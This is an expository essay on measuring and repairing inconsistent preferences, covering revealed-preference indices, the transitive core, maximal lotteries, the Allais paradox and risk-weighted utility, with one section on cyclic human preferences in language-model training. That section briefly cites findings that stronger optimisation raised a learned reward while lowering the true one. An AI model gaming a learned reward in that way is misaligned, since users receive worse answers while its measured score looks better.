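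The swaps ordering can conflict with more cautious approaches. Suppose someone chooses A over B 49 times and B over C 49 times, then chooses B once from all three and chooses C over A once. The swaps ordering is A, B, C, but a criterion from Bernheim and Rangel puts C above A, because the person never chose A when C was available.

### From menus to shopping baskets

A shopper can divide a budget in infinitely many ways, so counting the better options no longer works. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, instead measure the area or volume of the budget set that the better baskets occupy, and average it over the shopper's choices.

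The recovery condition for budgets is stricter than the one for menus. Within each budget, better baskets must have a higher probability density than worse ones. Any basket that the shopper chooses with positive probability, or that lies on a line from which the shopper chooses with positive probability, must be optimal.

The method can recover the preference of a shopper who usually buys the best basket but sometimes picks one at random from the whole budget set. Lu and Netzer show that such random choices are equally far from every preference they consider. Whatever the preference, the second of two baskets drawn at random from the set has a one-half chance of being better than the first. The noise therefore adds the same distance to every candidate preference, and the deliberate choices determine which candidate is closest. The method also works for a continuous version of the Bradley–Terry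 model, and for the effects of defaults or presentation if they average out.

Measuring area fails for a more realistic shopper who always spends the whole budget but sometimes picks the wrong basket. All of this shopper's choices lie on the budget line, which has no area. For a single budget, a preference that treats every basket on the line as equally good fits perfectly, whatever the shopper really prefers. With two goods, one can sometimes fix this by describing each choice by the quantity of one good and measuring length instead.

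This fix doesn't always work. In one of Lu and Netzer's examples, a person's risk aversion varies each time they choose how much insurance to buy. If it varies uniformly between 1 and 3 around a true value of 2, the swaps method gives an estimate of at least 3. Small changes in risk aversion have less effect on the amount of insurance when risk aversion is high, so the choices bunch together at the cautious end. The method can also fail when it takes people effort to learn what the options are worth to them.

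### What the indices have found

In a 2001 experiment, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry had children and young adults each choose from 11 menus of bundles of two goods. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalyse the results.

| Age | Participants | Violated GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | 74% |
| 11 | 42 | 38% |
| 21 | 55 | 35% |

Most of the improvement came before the age of 11. Overall, 70 of the 128 participants were fully consistent. Among the other 58, the swaps index ranked people almost exactly as Houtman–Maks did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but its correlation with Afriat's index was only 0.51. The swaps index and Houtman–Maks still disagreed about some individuals. One participant's choices could be made consistent by dropping two of the 11 observations or by making five swaps, whereas another's required dropping three observations or making three swaps.

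Echenique and colleagues studied two years of food purchases by 494 American households, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They found that 396 households, or 80%, violated GARP. The typical money pump index was about 6% of food spending, or roughly $12.80 a month. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households had higher indices.

Choi and colleagues found some of the same patterns when they applied Afriat's index to a large field experiment. Lu and Netzer cite the 2014 paper by Choi and colleagues for a correlation between consistency and wealth, but this doesn't show that consistent choices make people richer. Wealthier people may have had more schooling, for example, and Lu and Netzer also cite a 2018 study by Kim and colleagues on how education affects consistency.

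A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how easily other behaviour would pass. If one of two budgets contains everything the other does, no pair of choices that use up the money can violate GARP. Researchers therefore often compare people with simulated shoppers who choose at random. When Echenique and colleagues did this with the same households' budgets, only three or four of the 494 simulated shoppers violated GARP, so the real households looked far less consistent than random ones. This is probably because someone who spreads their spending randomly over hundreds of products ends up with a similar mix every time. So passing GARP is weak evidence that a shopper has chosen carefully.

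### Significance and computation

Some apparent cycles may come from errors in the data. The supermarket records gave shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons. Echenique and colleagues asked how large a money pump could arise if every household were consistent and only the prices were wrong. They assumed normally distributed price errors with a standard deviation of 1.11 cents per unit, based on the coupon discounts. With errors that large, no household's violations were significant at the 5% level. They could reject consistency for about 5% of households only by cutting the assumed error to a fifth of that size.

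This shows only that price errors could explain the cycles. The test compares each money pump with an upper bound on what errors could produce, so it rejects consistency less often than its stated significance level implies. It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period. Mononen (2022), cited by Lu and Netzer, proposes statistical tests based on several of the indices and faster ways to calculate those indices.

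The money pump index is also hard to compute. With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10^25 possible cycles, and finding the exact average is NP-hard. Echenique and colleagues therefore looked only at cycles of up to four purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) uses sampling to estimate the average over cycles of every length.

The method puts a household's purchases in a random order. It then checks every pair of purchases, and every run of three or more consecutive purchases, closed into a loop by a step from the last back to the first. For 26 purchases this gives 625 loops. Loops of some lengths appear in more orders than others, so the method weights each loop to correct for this. It repeats the process with new random orders, about 1,200 for most households, and takes a weighted average of the loops that violate GARP.

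The average index for the 396 inconsistent households was 6.07%, compared with 6.10% using only short cycles, so the earlier shortcut made almost no difference in these data. Sampling would work less well for a shopper whose only violations were in very long cycles, because random orders would rarely include those cycles.

Kader points to Demuynck and Rehbeck's 2023 integer programs for the Varian and Houtman–Maks indices and says that solvers usually handle these programs quickly. They make the best repair under each index easier to find, but they don't determine whether to cut budgets, drop purchases or count swaps.

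## Can a cycle be left unbroken?

Most of the repair rules so far produce a single ranking of the flats by overruling something the person said. Someone who can't justify overruling any particular preference could settle for less than a full ranking, or keep the whole cycle and look for a way of choosing that doesn't need a ranking.

### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes testing each preference against every other option. "x is at least as good as y" survives if two things hold for every option z:

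- If z is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as y.
- If y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

The preferences that survive form the transitive core. In the running example, the preference for A over B fails because B is better than C but A is not. The preference for B over C fails in the same way because of A, and the preference for C over A fails because of B. The preferences for A, B and C over D all survive. A over D survives, for example, because the only other flat at least as good as A is C, and C is also better than D. In the core, D is therefore worst, and A, B and C are unranked against each other.

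Nishimura proves that, when the person has compared every pair, only this rule satisfies six conditions and always returns a transitive relation (which may have gaps):

- **Prudence.** The result includes "x is at least as good as y" only if the person's choices reveal it.
- **Revealed preference.** The result keeps every preference that is not part of a cycle.
- **Neutrality.** The names of the options make no difference.
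- **Inverse.** Reversing all the person's preferences reverses the result.
- **Downward consistency.** A preference that survives among many options also survives among fewer.
- **Upward consistency.** A preference that survives in every group of three options survives overall.

The first three conditions are enough to settle the example of the flats. The preferences involving D aren't part of any cycle, so they stay. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the person's preferences stay the same, so by neutrality a rule that keeps one link of the cycle must keep all three. But if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then by transitivity A is at least as good as C. The person never said that, so prudence forbids it, and all three links must be removed.

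This argument works only because it ignores the sums of money. The three preferences are no longer interchangeable once the sums are included, because renaming the flats would turn a preference worth 9 into one worth 2. The transitive core ignores the sums, so it treats the preference for A over B as no more secure than the preference for C over A.

The core can keep some preferences that appear in a cycle. In an example adapted from Nishimura, someone ranks ten flats consistently from best to worst, except that they prefer the worst to the best. Each of their 45 preferences then belongs to some cycle. The core keeps the 28 preferences among the eight middle flats and drops the 17 that involve the best or the worst flat. That is still a lot to drop, since reversing one preference would have made the ordering consistent.

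In other cases the core adds information. Suppose the coffee drinker prefers less sugar but notices only differences of more than 1,000 grains. An unsweetened cup and a cup with one grain taste the same to them, but they can tell only the unsweetened cup from a cup with 1,001 grains. The core therefore ranks the unsweetened cup strictly above the one-grain cup. Nishimura proves that for preferences of this kind the core recovers the full underlying order, provided the options differ by more than twice the smallest noticeable amount.

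The method needs a complete set of comparisons. If someone prefers A to B and B to C but has never compared A with C, the test removes both preferences, even though they are consistent. Nishimura shows that no rule can satisfy all six conditions when comparisons may be missing, and leaves open what to do in that case.

### Ranking only what the person never chose against

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from choices instead of judgements about pairs. They rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and they accept that conflicting choices leave some pairs unranked. They define what is better for a person by what the person chooses, whereas Nishimura tries to recover a true preference that mistakes have hidden.

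Choices between two flats at a time aren't enough, because the criterion would reproduce the cycle. Suppose the person also takes B when A, B and C are all on offer. Then B ranks above C, because the person never takes C when B is available, and C ranks above A, because the person never takes A when C is available. A and B are not ranked against each other, since the person has taken each when the other was available. This relation isn't transitive, but it has no cycle, and B is the only flat with nothing ranked above it.

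Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion never produces a cycle if the data include a choice from every finite menu. The person has to choose from a menu of all the options in a supposed cycle, and the option they choose can't rank below any other on that menu. They also prove that no other criterion can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice.

The drawback is that an option can count as best on a menu even if the person never chooses it from that menu. When only A and B are available, the person chooses A, but B also counts as best because they chose it from the menu of three. In a similar example from Bernheim and Rangel, a shopper buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. On the longer menu, both strawberry jam and buying nothing could reasonably count as the shopper's best option.

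The criterion also ignores how often each choice occurs. In the earlier example of 100 choices, from Apesteguia and Ballester, it ranked C above A because of one choice, while the swaps ordering was A, B, C. The transitive core also disagrees with the swaps ordering. If the single choice of B from all three options makes A and B tied, the core puts B above A, because B is better than C and A is not.

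If people sometimes make mistakes, the swaps ordering is more believable here, since 98 of the 100 choices support it. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, a single choice of A over C would leave that pair unranked. More choices from the same menus can only remove rankings, so a long enough record of noisy choices would leave nothing ranked. The criterion is better suited to someone whose choices are stable but depend on the menu or how the options are presented.

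### Ties and gaps

One could call A, B and C equally good instead of leaving them unranked. Either way, D comes last and the person may take any of the other three. But if two options are equally good, adding a small bonus to one must make it better than the other, which need not happen if they are unranked, as with the Fabergé egg. Calling A and B equally good would therefore make B with a gift of 1 better than A, although the person would pay 9 to have A instead of B.

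Heitzig points out in *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* that the distinction also matters when several people choose together. Suppose the person is looking for a flat with a friend. Calling A and B equally desirable can be a request to treat them alike, so that a shortlist includes both or neither. If the person says they are undecided, that can be a way of asking the friend to decide, perhaps because the friend knows the area better.

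Ties also spread to more pairs of options than gaps do. In the example with ten flats, a single cycle runs through all of them, so the smallest transitive relation that contains the person's preferences makes all ten equally good. The transitive core keeps 28 strict preferences from the same answers.

Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe a person with two relations, which avoids having to choose one treatment. The first contains the preferences the person is sure of, and is transitive but may have gaps. The second contains what the person chooses from each pair, and is complete but may have cycles. If the person chooses x over y and is sure that y is at least as good as z, they must also choose x over z. The transitive core is the largest set of sure preferences that meets this condition for a given set of choices.

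To choose from a menu, the person first discards any option that is surely worse than another. They then accept the top cycle of the remaining options, the smallest group whose members all beat every remaining option outside it. For the flats, this group is A, B and C.

The discarding step is needed because an inferior option can be part of the top cycle. Suppose the list also includes a flat identical to C except for a broken heater, which makes it worse by 0.50. The person still prefers this flat to A, because C was better than A by 1. B beats the flat with the broken heater, and A beats B, so this flat belongs to the top cycle unless the person first discards it for being surely worse than C.

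### A utility for each pair

Peter Fishburn proposed a theory in 1982 that keeps the cycle and still gives precise predictions. It assigns a number φ(x,y) to each pair of options, and the agent prefers x to y when the number is positive. The function φ is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(x,y) = −φ(y,x). It is also bilinear, so for two lotteries p and q it is an average over all combinations of their outcomes:

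φ(p,q) = Σ p(a)q(b)φ(a,b).

In *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) note that ordinary expected utility is the special case φ(p,q) = u(p) − u(q), which rules out cycles. In the general case, φ(A,C) need not follow from φ(A,B) and φ(B,C).

Regret theory gives one reason why preferences might take this form. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 that people anticipate how they will feel when they learn what the other option would have paid. In Nishimura's version, a person prefers gamble X to gamble Y if

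Σ pᵢ Q(u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ)) > 0,

where pᵢ is the probability of state i, and Q measures regret or its opposite, rejoicing. Large differences count more than proportionally. Nishimura illustrates this with three equally likely states and gambles with the following utilities.

| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose Q squares each difference and keeps its sign. Choosing X over Y brings a gain of 2 in state 1, which counts as 4, and losses of 1 in the other two states, which count as −1 each. The average is (4 − 1 − 1)/3, or 2/3, so the person prefers X to Y. By the same calculation, the person prefers Y to Z and Z to X.

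All three gambles have the same chances of the same utilities, so this cycle arises only because the same event determines all three outcomes. If the person drew each outcome separately, the gambles would be identical and φ would be zero for every pair. Brandl and Brandt note that regret theory and Fishburn's theory coincide when the gambles are independent. Independent gambles can still form a cycle if they have different prizes, as the Steinhaus–Trybula lotteries do when φ depends only on which prize is larger.

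Bikhchandani and Segal proved in 2011 that regret preferences are transitive only when they reduce to expected utility. Nishimura concludes that whatever regret theory explains beyond expected utility depends on its cycles. Repairing the cycles completely would therefore also remove the regret.

### The lottery that no other lottery beats

An agent with a cycle has no best flat, but in Fishburn's theory it always has a best lottery over flats, called a maximal lottery. A lottery p is maximal if φ(p,q) is never negative for any lottery q. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Fishburn developed it in 1984.

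To find it for the running example, treat the sums of money as values of φ. This is an assumption, because what someone would pay to swap two flats need not average across gambles in this way. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of flats A, B and C. D gets no weight, because the other flats all beat it. The lottery's average advantage over each of the three flats is then:

- over A: c − 9b
- over B: 9a − 2c
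- over C: 2b − a

None of these can be negative, and their average, weighted by a, b and c, is the lottery's advantage over itself, which is zero. So each of them must be zero, which gives c = 9b and a = 2b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they are 1/6 for A, 1/12 for B and 3/4 for C.

C gets by far the most weight, even though the ordering that overturns the least total strength puts A first. In a cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. A beats B by 9 and loses to C by only 1, so C must have nine times B's weight to keep A from being preferred to the lottery. Raising the preference for A over B from 9 to 90 would increase C's weight to 97% and cut A's to 2%, although the person's opinion of A has only improved.

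So the weights only ensure that there is no alternative the person would prefer on average. They don't measure how good each flat is. Always taking A comes close to meeting the same condition, since A loses to only one flat, and only by 1. A person who cares about that margin has a reason to use the lottery, but it seems a weak reason to end up in C three times out of four.

The lottery has some advantages over the nearest ordering. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes it as a two-player game's solution, which a computer can find efficiently, whereas finding a nearest ordering is NP-hard. The paper also reports that near-duplicates can't distort the result. If a second flat identical to B comes on the market, the two share B's 1/12 and nothing else changes. Removing D makes no difference either.

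The weights can be read as shares instead of probabilities. Brandl and Brandt apply the method to 100 delegates dividing a national budget, whose majority preferences among four proposals contain a cycle. The result is one-sixth of proposal A, one-sixth of B and two-thirds of C, which the delegates could adopt as a compromise budget without drawing lots. Similarly, the person could spend nine months of the year in flat C, two in A and one in B. This reading assumes that the value of each part grows in proportion to its size, which is doubtful for budgets and more doubtful for flats, because the person would have to keep moving.

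### Can the agent still be exploited?

Brandl and Brandt defend such preferences against the money pump. They quote Fishburn's remark that the argument "applies transitive thinking" to "an intransitive world". They also argue that the pump depends on offering the agent only a few options at a time. An agent who can choose any lottery over the three flats picks the maximal one and has no reason to swap it.

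This protects the agent only in a narrow sense. The agent is indifferent between the lottery and each of A, B and C, so a small payment is enough to make them swap. Suppose they hold a ticket for the lottery, their preferences over money add to φ, and they consider each offer separately. A broker could pay them 0.10 to exchange the ticket for A, charge them 0.90 to exchange A for C, and pay them 0.10 to exchange C for a new ticket. They would then hold a lottery ticket again, but be 0.70 poorer.

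The person can still be money-pumped after the draw, because whichever flat they get, they prefer one of the others to it. If they draw C, they would pay up to 2 for B, then up to 9 for A, and the original pump can begin. They could avoid this by treating the draw as final, but that is resolute choice again, and it means refusing a flat they prefer. A maximal lottery therefore gives an agent with cyclic preferences a way to choose, but the agent still needs a policy for later offers.

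### Cycles in training data for language models

Developers face the same problem when they train language models on people's comparisons of answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model gives each answer a score and training favours answers with high scores. These scores can't represent a cycle, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that combining many people's preferences can produce one, as in Condorcet's elections.

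Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the score with a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one of two answers to the same prompt over the other. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), developers can fit this model by choosing the parameters that give the recorded comparisons the highest probability. Training then looks for a policy (a set of probabilities for giving each answer) that no rival policy beats more than half the time.

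*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) writes this as a game between two policies, π₁ and π₂. The first tries to maximise the following quantity and the second tries to minimise it:

P(π₁'s answer beats π₂'s) − τ·KL(π₁, π₀) + τ·KL(π₂, π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much each policy differs from a reference policy π₀, and τ sets the penalty for differing. If τ is zero, the solution is a maximal lottery, where the payoffs are margins of victory instead of sums of money.

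Suppose people prefer answer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives A the highest score, as the Bradley–Terry fit did earlier. A policy that only maximises this score always answers A, which loses to C 60% of the time. The Nash policy without a penalty answers A one-sixth of the time, B one-sixth and C two-thirds, and it wins half its comparisons against each answer.

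*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states the general guarantee that a Nash policy wins at least half the time against any other model that gives a single answer. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proposes an alternative in which a model moves step by step from its current answer to ones that people tend to prefer. This approach and the Nash policy can favour different answers. In a simple chain of this kind, the model draws one of the other two answers at random and switches to it with the probability that people prefer it to the current one. With the percentages above, the model would spend about 45% of its time on A, 35% on C and 20% on B, whereas the Nash policy favours C.

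The guarantee of winning half the time holds for an exact solution and for the population's real preferences. In practice, developers estimate those preferences from a sample, and training can exploit the errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger optimisation raised a learned reward while lowering the true one. It also cites a 2025 paper by Gupta and colleagues as finding that general preference models remain vulnerable. A preference model that can represent a cycle may therefore still be inaccurate, and the guarantee alone doesn't show that users would like the resulting answers better.

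### Reasoning from contradictory preferences

A person can also hold preferences that directly contradict each other, such as wanting a painting on their office wall and wanting the wall to be bare. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so an assistant that reasoned from these two preferences could reach absurd conclusions.

The argument needs only one rule about preferences, which is that someone who prefers not having the painting does not prefer having it. The steps are:

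1. The person prefers having the painting.
2. So they prefer having the painting or they prefer flooding the office. (An "or" statement is true if either part is.)
3. They also prefer not having the painting, so by the rule they don't prefer having it.
4. From steps 2 and 3, they prefer flooding the office.

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply everything. One such logic proposed for preferences rejects the last step, disjunctive syllogism, which infers the second half of an "or" statement from the falsity of the first. The step is unreliable here because only the preference for the painting supported the "or" statement, and that preference is still there. One may still infer each of the conflicting preferences and the "or" statement, but nothing about flooding. Disjunctive syllogism remains safe where preferences don't conflict.

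The proposal covers only preferences between having something and not having it, so it has to be extended before it can deal with a cycle among flats. In classical logic, the three preferences in the cycle contradict one another only if we also assume transitivity. A is then both better and worse than C, and the same goes for the other two pairs. A paraconsistent logic would keep these contradictions from implying unrelated preferences, such as that D is better than A. But it would still keep both each preference among A, B and C and its opposite, and it has no rule for acting on them. The owner of the office would likewise still have to decide whether to hang the painting.

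## How are inconsistent preferences over gambles repaired?

The options so far have mostly been things a person gets for certain, such as a flat or a basket of fruit. But many decisions, such as whether to have a risky operation, are choices between lotteries. Preferences over lotteries can be inconsistent even if they contain no cycle.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Mixing lottery p with lottery r means playing p with some probability and r otherwise. The first two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two are:

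- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: p is at least as good as q if and only if p mixed with r is at least as good as q mixed with r in the same proportion, whatever r is.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

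With just the first two axioms, utilities represent only the order of someone's preferences. If someone ranks flats A, B and C in that order, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit as well as 100, 2 and 1. Continuity implies that they are indifferent between B and some gamble that gives either A or C. If that gamble has a 70% chance of A, and we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) = 0.7. Independence lets us replace B with this gamble in any larger lottery without changing how good the lottery is, so we can value every lottery by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

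Someone violates continuity if they prefer $2 to $1 but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the extra dollar. niplav suggests that some violations of this kind make sense for an agent that dislikes gambling itself, whatever the prizes.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation of independence in 1953. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, presents it as a draw from the numbers 1 to 100. A person chooses between gambles K and L, then between M and N.

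| Number drawn | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| 2–11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $0 |

Most people prefer K to L, because K guarantees a million. They also prefer N to M, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No expected-utility function fits both answers. Writing utilities in terms of millions:

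- K over L requires u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), so 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).
- N over M requires 0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1), so 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are. In the table, K and L pay the same on numbers 12 to 100, so by independence we can ignore those numbers. That leaves a choice between a sure million and a gamble, G, with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. M and N also pay the same on numbers 12 to 100, and ignoring those leaves the same choice. So preferring K to L implies that the sure million is better than G, and preferring N to M implies the opposite.

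The rules for breaking cycles change nothing here, because the two answers compare four different lotteries and form no cycle. By Suzumura's theorem, a consistent ordering can keep both answers, and HodgeRank would fit them with no residual. They conflict only if we use independence to derive further preferences. K over L then implies M over N, which contradicts the person's second answer, but we can't tell from the two answers alone which one to give up.

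### Why graphs are not enough

niplav considers drawing preferences over lotteries as a graph of the lotteries' outcomes, with a number on each arrow for the strength of the preference, and proposes HodgeRank to make the numbers consistent. But many inconsistent preferences can't be drawn this way.

Suppose someone will get either flat A or flat B. They prefer a 75% chance of A to a 25% chance of A, but they also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 70% chance of A. The first preference implies an arrow from A to B, and the second implies an arrow from B to A. Drawing both arrows shows that the preferences conflict, but not which lotteries the person prefers to which.

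Making each lottery a separate point in the graph works for a short list, but the graph would not show that K and L differ in the same way as M and N, so the Allais answers would again look consistent. Even with two outcomes, there is a different lottery for every probability between 0 and 1, and a preference relation over all of them can be too complicated to write down. In niplav's extreme example, an agent prefers one lottery to another depending on whether a computer could calculate the probabilities. niplav found no method for repairing arbitrary relations over lotteries. Existing methods assume something about the source of the inconsistency, do without a complete ordering, or work with a finite record of choices.

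### Correcting for known biases

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001), Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker assume that two biases distort people's answers. Loss aversion makes a loss count for more than an equal gain, and probability weighting gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Both come from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people choose between gambles.

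The method was designed for health surveys. Suppose a researcher wants to know a patient's utility for living with back pain, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. The researcher asks the patient what chance of success would make her indifferent between the pain and a treatment that either cures or kills her. If she says 90%, expected utility implies that living with the pain has a utility of 0.90. The researcher could also describe a gamble between full health and death and ask which state of health would be just as good. *Debiasing or regularisation* (Sugden 2022) explains that the two questions often give different utilities, and that people seem more averse to risk when answering the first.

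Bleichrodt and colleagues' explanation is that the first question makes the pain a reference point, so death counts as a loss. If u is the utility of living with the pain, a cure is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. Let w(p) be the weight she gives to a probability p, and λ her loss aversion. She is indifferent when

w(p)(1 − u) = λ w(1 − p)u,

which gives

u = w(p) / (w(p) + λ w(1 − p)).

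Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, use this formula with separate weights for gains and losses. For a simple case, take one common curve for both,

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61),

and a loss aversion of 2.25. A 90% chance then has a weight of 0.712 and a 10% chance a weight of 0.186, so the corrected utility is

0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.186) = 0.63.

In the second question every outcome is a gain compared with death, so u = w(p). The same patient would treat the pain as equal to a gamble with about an 82% chance of full health. The two questions give utilities of 0.90 and 0.82 without correction, but both give 0.63 after it.

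The corrected figure is lower than both of her answers, so it isn't a compromise between them. It also depends heavily on the parameters. With a loss aversion of 1.5, her first answer would give 0.72.

Bleichrodt and colleagues report that their correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods in an experiment. Lipman and colleagues tested a similar correction on 99 students, measuring each student's loss aversion and probability weighting separately. They compared answers about gambles with answers about how many years of life a student would give up for full health. These two kinds of answers gave significantly different utilities for three health states before correction, but not afterwards.

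Agreement between methods is some evidence for the correction, but both methods could be wrong in the same way. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, find that a leading version of prospect theory explains their data poorly. If the model of the biases is wrong, using it to correct preferences may add new errors.

For the Allais choices, the method would estimate the person's utilities from their other choices and use them to decide which answer to change. If u(0) = 0, expected utility favours K and M when the utility of a million is more than 10/11 of the utility of five million, and L and N when it is less.

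Sugden objects to calling the result a true preference. Expected utility theory requires a person to act on one of the orderings that satisfy its axioms, but doesn't specify which, so it has no concept of a true preference or of a bias. He suggests reading the correction as "regularisation" instead. A health service needs consistent numbers to divide its budget, and the method provides some that stay close to what patients said. On this reading the patients need not have made a mistake. (Bleichrodt and colleagues would rather have interviewers ask people to reconsider, and offer the formula for when that isn't possible.)

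### The rational core

A more cautious repair keeps only a consistent part of the person's preferences. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, define the rational core as the largest part that satisfies independence and fits with the rest, much as Nishimura and Ok's sure preferences do. Fitting with the rest means that if the person says p is at least as good as q, and the core ranks q at least as high as r, the person must also say p is at least as good as r. The same applies if the core contains the first comparison instead of the second. Without this condition, there may be no largest part that is transitive and satisfies independence. With it, the core always exists and is transitive.

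Finding the core takes two steps. The first takes the transitive core, which keeps a comparison only if it passes the test against every other option. The second keeps "x is at least as good as y" only if it still holds when both lotteries are mixed with every other lottery in every proportion. Reversing the steps can leave too many preferences.

Suppose the person's preferences are continuous, meet a mild technical condition, and are already transitive, so the first step changes nothing. If the core ranked K over L, independence would require it to rank M over N too. But the person prefers N to M, so the core can't rank K over L. It can't rank N over M for the same reason, so it leaves both pairs unranked.

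Under the same conditions, the core ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every utility function in some set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. It therefore behaves like Wentworth's committee of subagents with vetoes. For the Allais choices, some utility functions in the set value a million at more than 10/11 as much as five million, and others value it at less than 10/11 as much.

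The rational core also helps explain preference reversals, in which people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $5. The core can't include their preference for the safe bet. If it did, the fit condition would require the safe bet to be at least as good as $5, because the long shot is as good as $5. But the safe bet is worth only $4 to them, and more money is better. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok conclude that reversals probably come from comparisons people are unsure about.

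The mathematics doesn't fully support that interpretation, because the core is calculated from the preferences alone, without any measure of how confident the person is in them. Even if someone has thought about the Allais choices for years and stands by both answers, the core excludes both preferences.

### The closest expected-utility ordering

If someone has made many choices, we can also apply an index such as the swaps index, restricted to orderings that come from expected utility. Suppose a person faces each Allais choice ten times and picks K eight times and N seven times.

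| Ordering | Choices contradicted |
|---|---|
| K over L, N over M | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| K over L, M over N | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| L over K, N over M | 8 + 3 = 11 |

The first ordering fits best, with five contradictions, but it violates independence. The closest expected-utility ordering is the second, so the repair changes the preference for N. Any ordering would leave at least five contradictions, and requiring independence adds four more. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2021) note that Allais's critique led to theories that relax independence but still require an ordering, and such a theory would allow the first ordering.

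Each preference between two lotteries is a linear inequality in the utilities, so a computer can quickly check whether any utility function fits all of them. Finding the fewest preferences to drop so that the rest are consistent is still NP-hard, because it is NP-hard even when every option is a guaranteed outcome.

The index may also take precedence over the bias correction when the two give different answers. The index counts how often the person chose each option, while the correction depends on how much they value the money.

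### Is independence a requirement of rationality?

All three repairs assume that a violation of independence is a fault. Allais thought his choices were reasonable, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits them. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to the Allais choices: reject expected utility, as Buchak does; call the choices irrational; or redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit expected utility.

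In Buchak's theory, a person has a risk function R as well as utilities and probabilities. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus, for each step up to a better outcome, the gain in utility multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility (*Buchak on risk and rationality*, 2014).

Suppose R(p) = p², and the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

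| Gamble | Risk-weighted utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 1 |
| L | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| M | 0.11² = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| N | 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 | 0.20 |

The risk-weighted values give the usual choices, K and N. Expected utility with the same utilities gives L and N, so a repair that replaced R(p) with p would change the first choice from K, the sure million, to L.

According to Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Buchak argues that taking suitable means to one's ends requires every possible improvement to count in a gamble's favour, but that it need not count in proportion to its probability. He also notes that her formula is the same as one John Quiggin proposed in 1982 to describe how people behave. So the same formula can describe either a bias or a rational attitude to risk.

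Defenders of independence reply that numbers 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person takes, so they shouldn't affect the choice. Supporters of Buchak's view can answer that those numbers change the gamble as a whole. In the first pair, they make a million almost certain, and the person risks ending up with nothing only by choosing L.

Another reply is that a dealer can use the person's preferences as a money pump, taking fees for swaps that leave them no better off. Suppose the person would rather have a sure million than G. They start with M and pay a small fee to swap it for N. The dealer then reveals whether the number is above 11. If it is, they get nothing, as they would have with M. If it is 11 or below, they now hold G and pay another fee to swap it for a million. Either way they get what M would have paid, minus the fees. If they would rather have G, the dealer can do the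 same with L and K.

The person could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second swap or by sticking to N. As with cycles, the defence of the pump assumes that only what the agent can still reach matters. This assumption is more contentious here, because the person chose by considering the whole spread of outcomes, including those the draw later rules out. Buchak (2017) responds to critics on both the Allais choices and Dutch books in *Replies to Commentators*.

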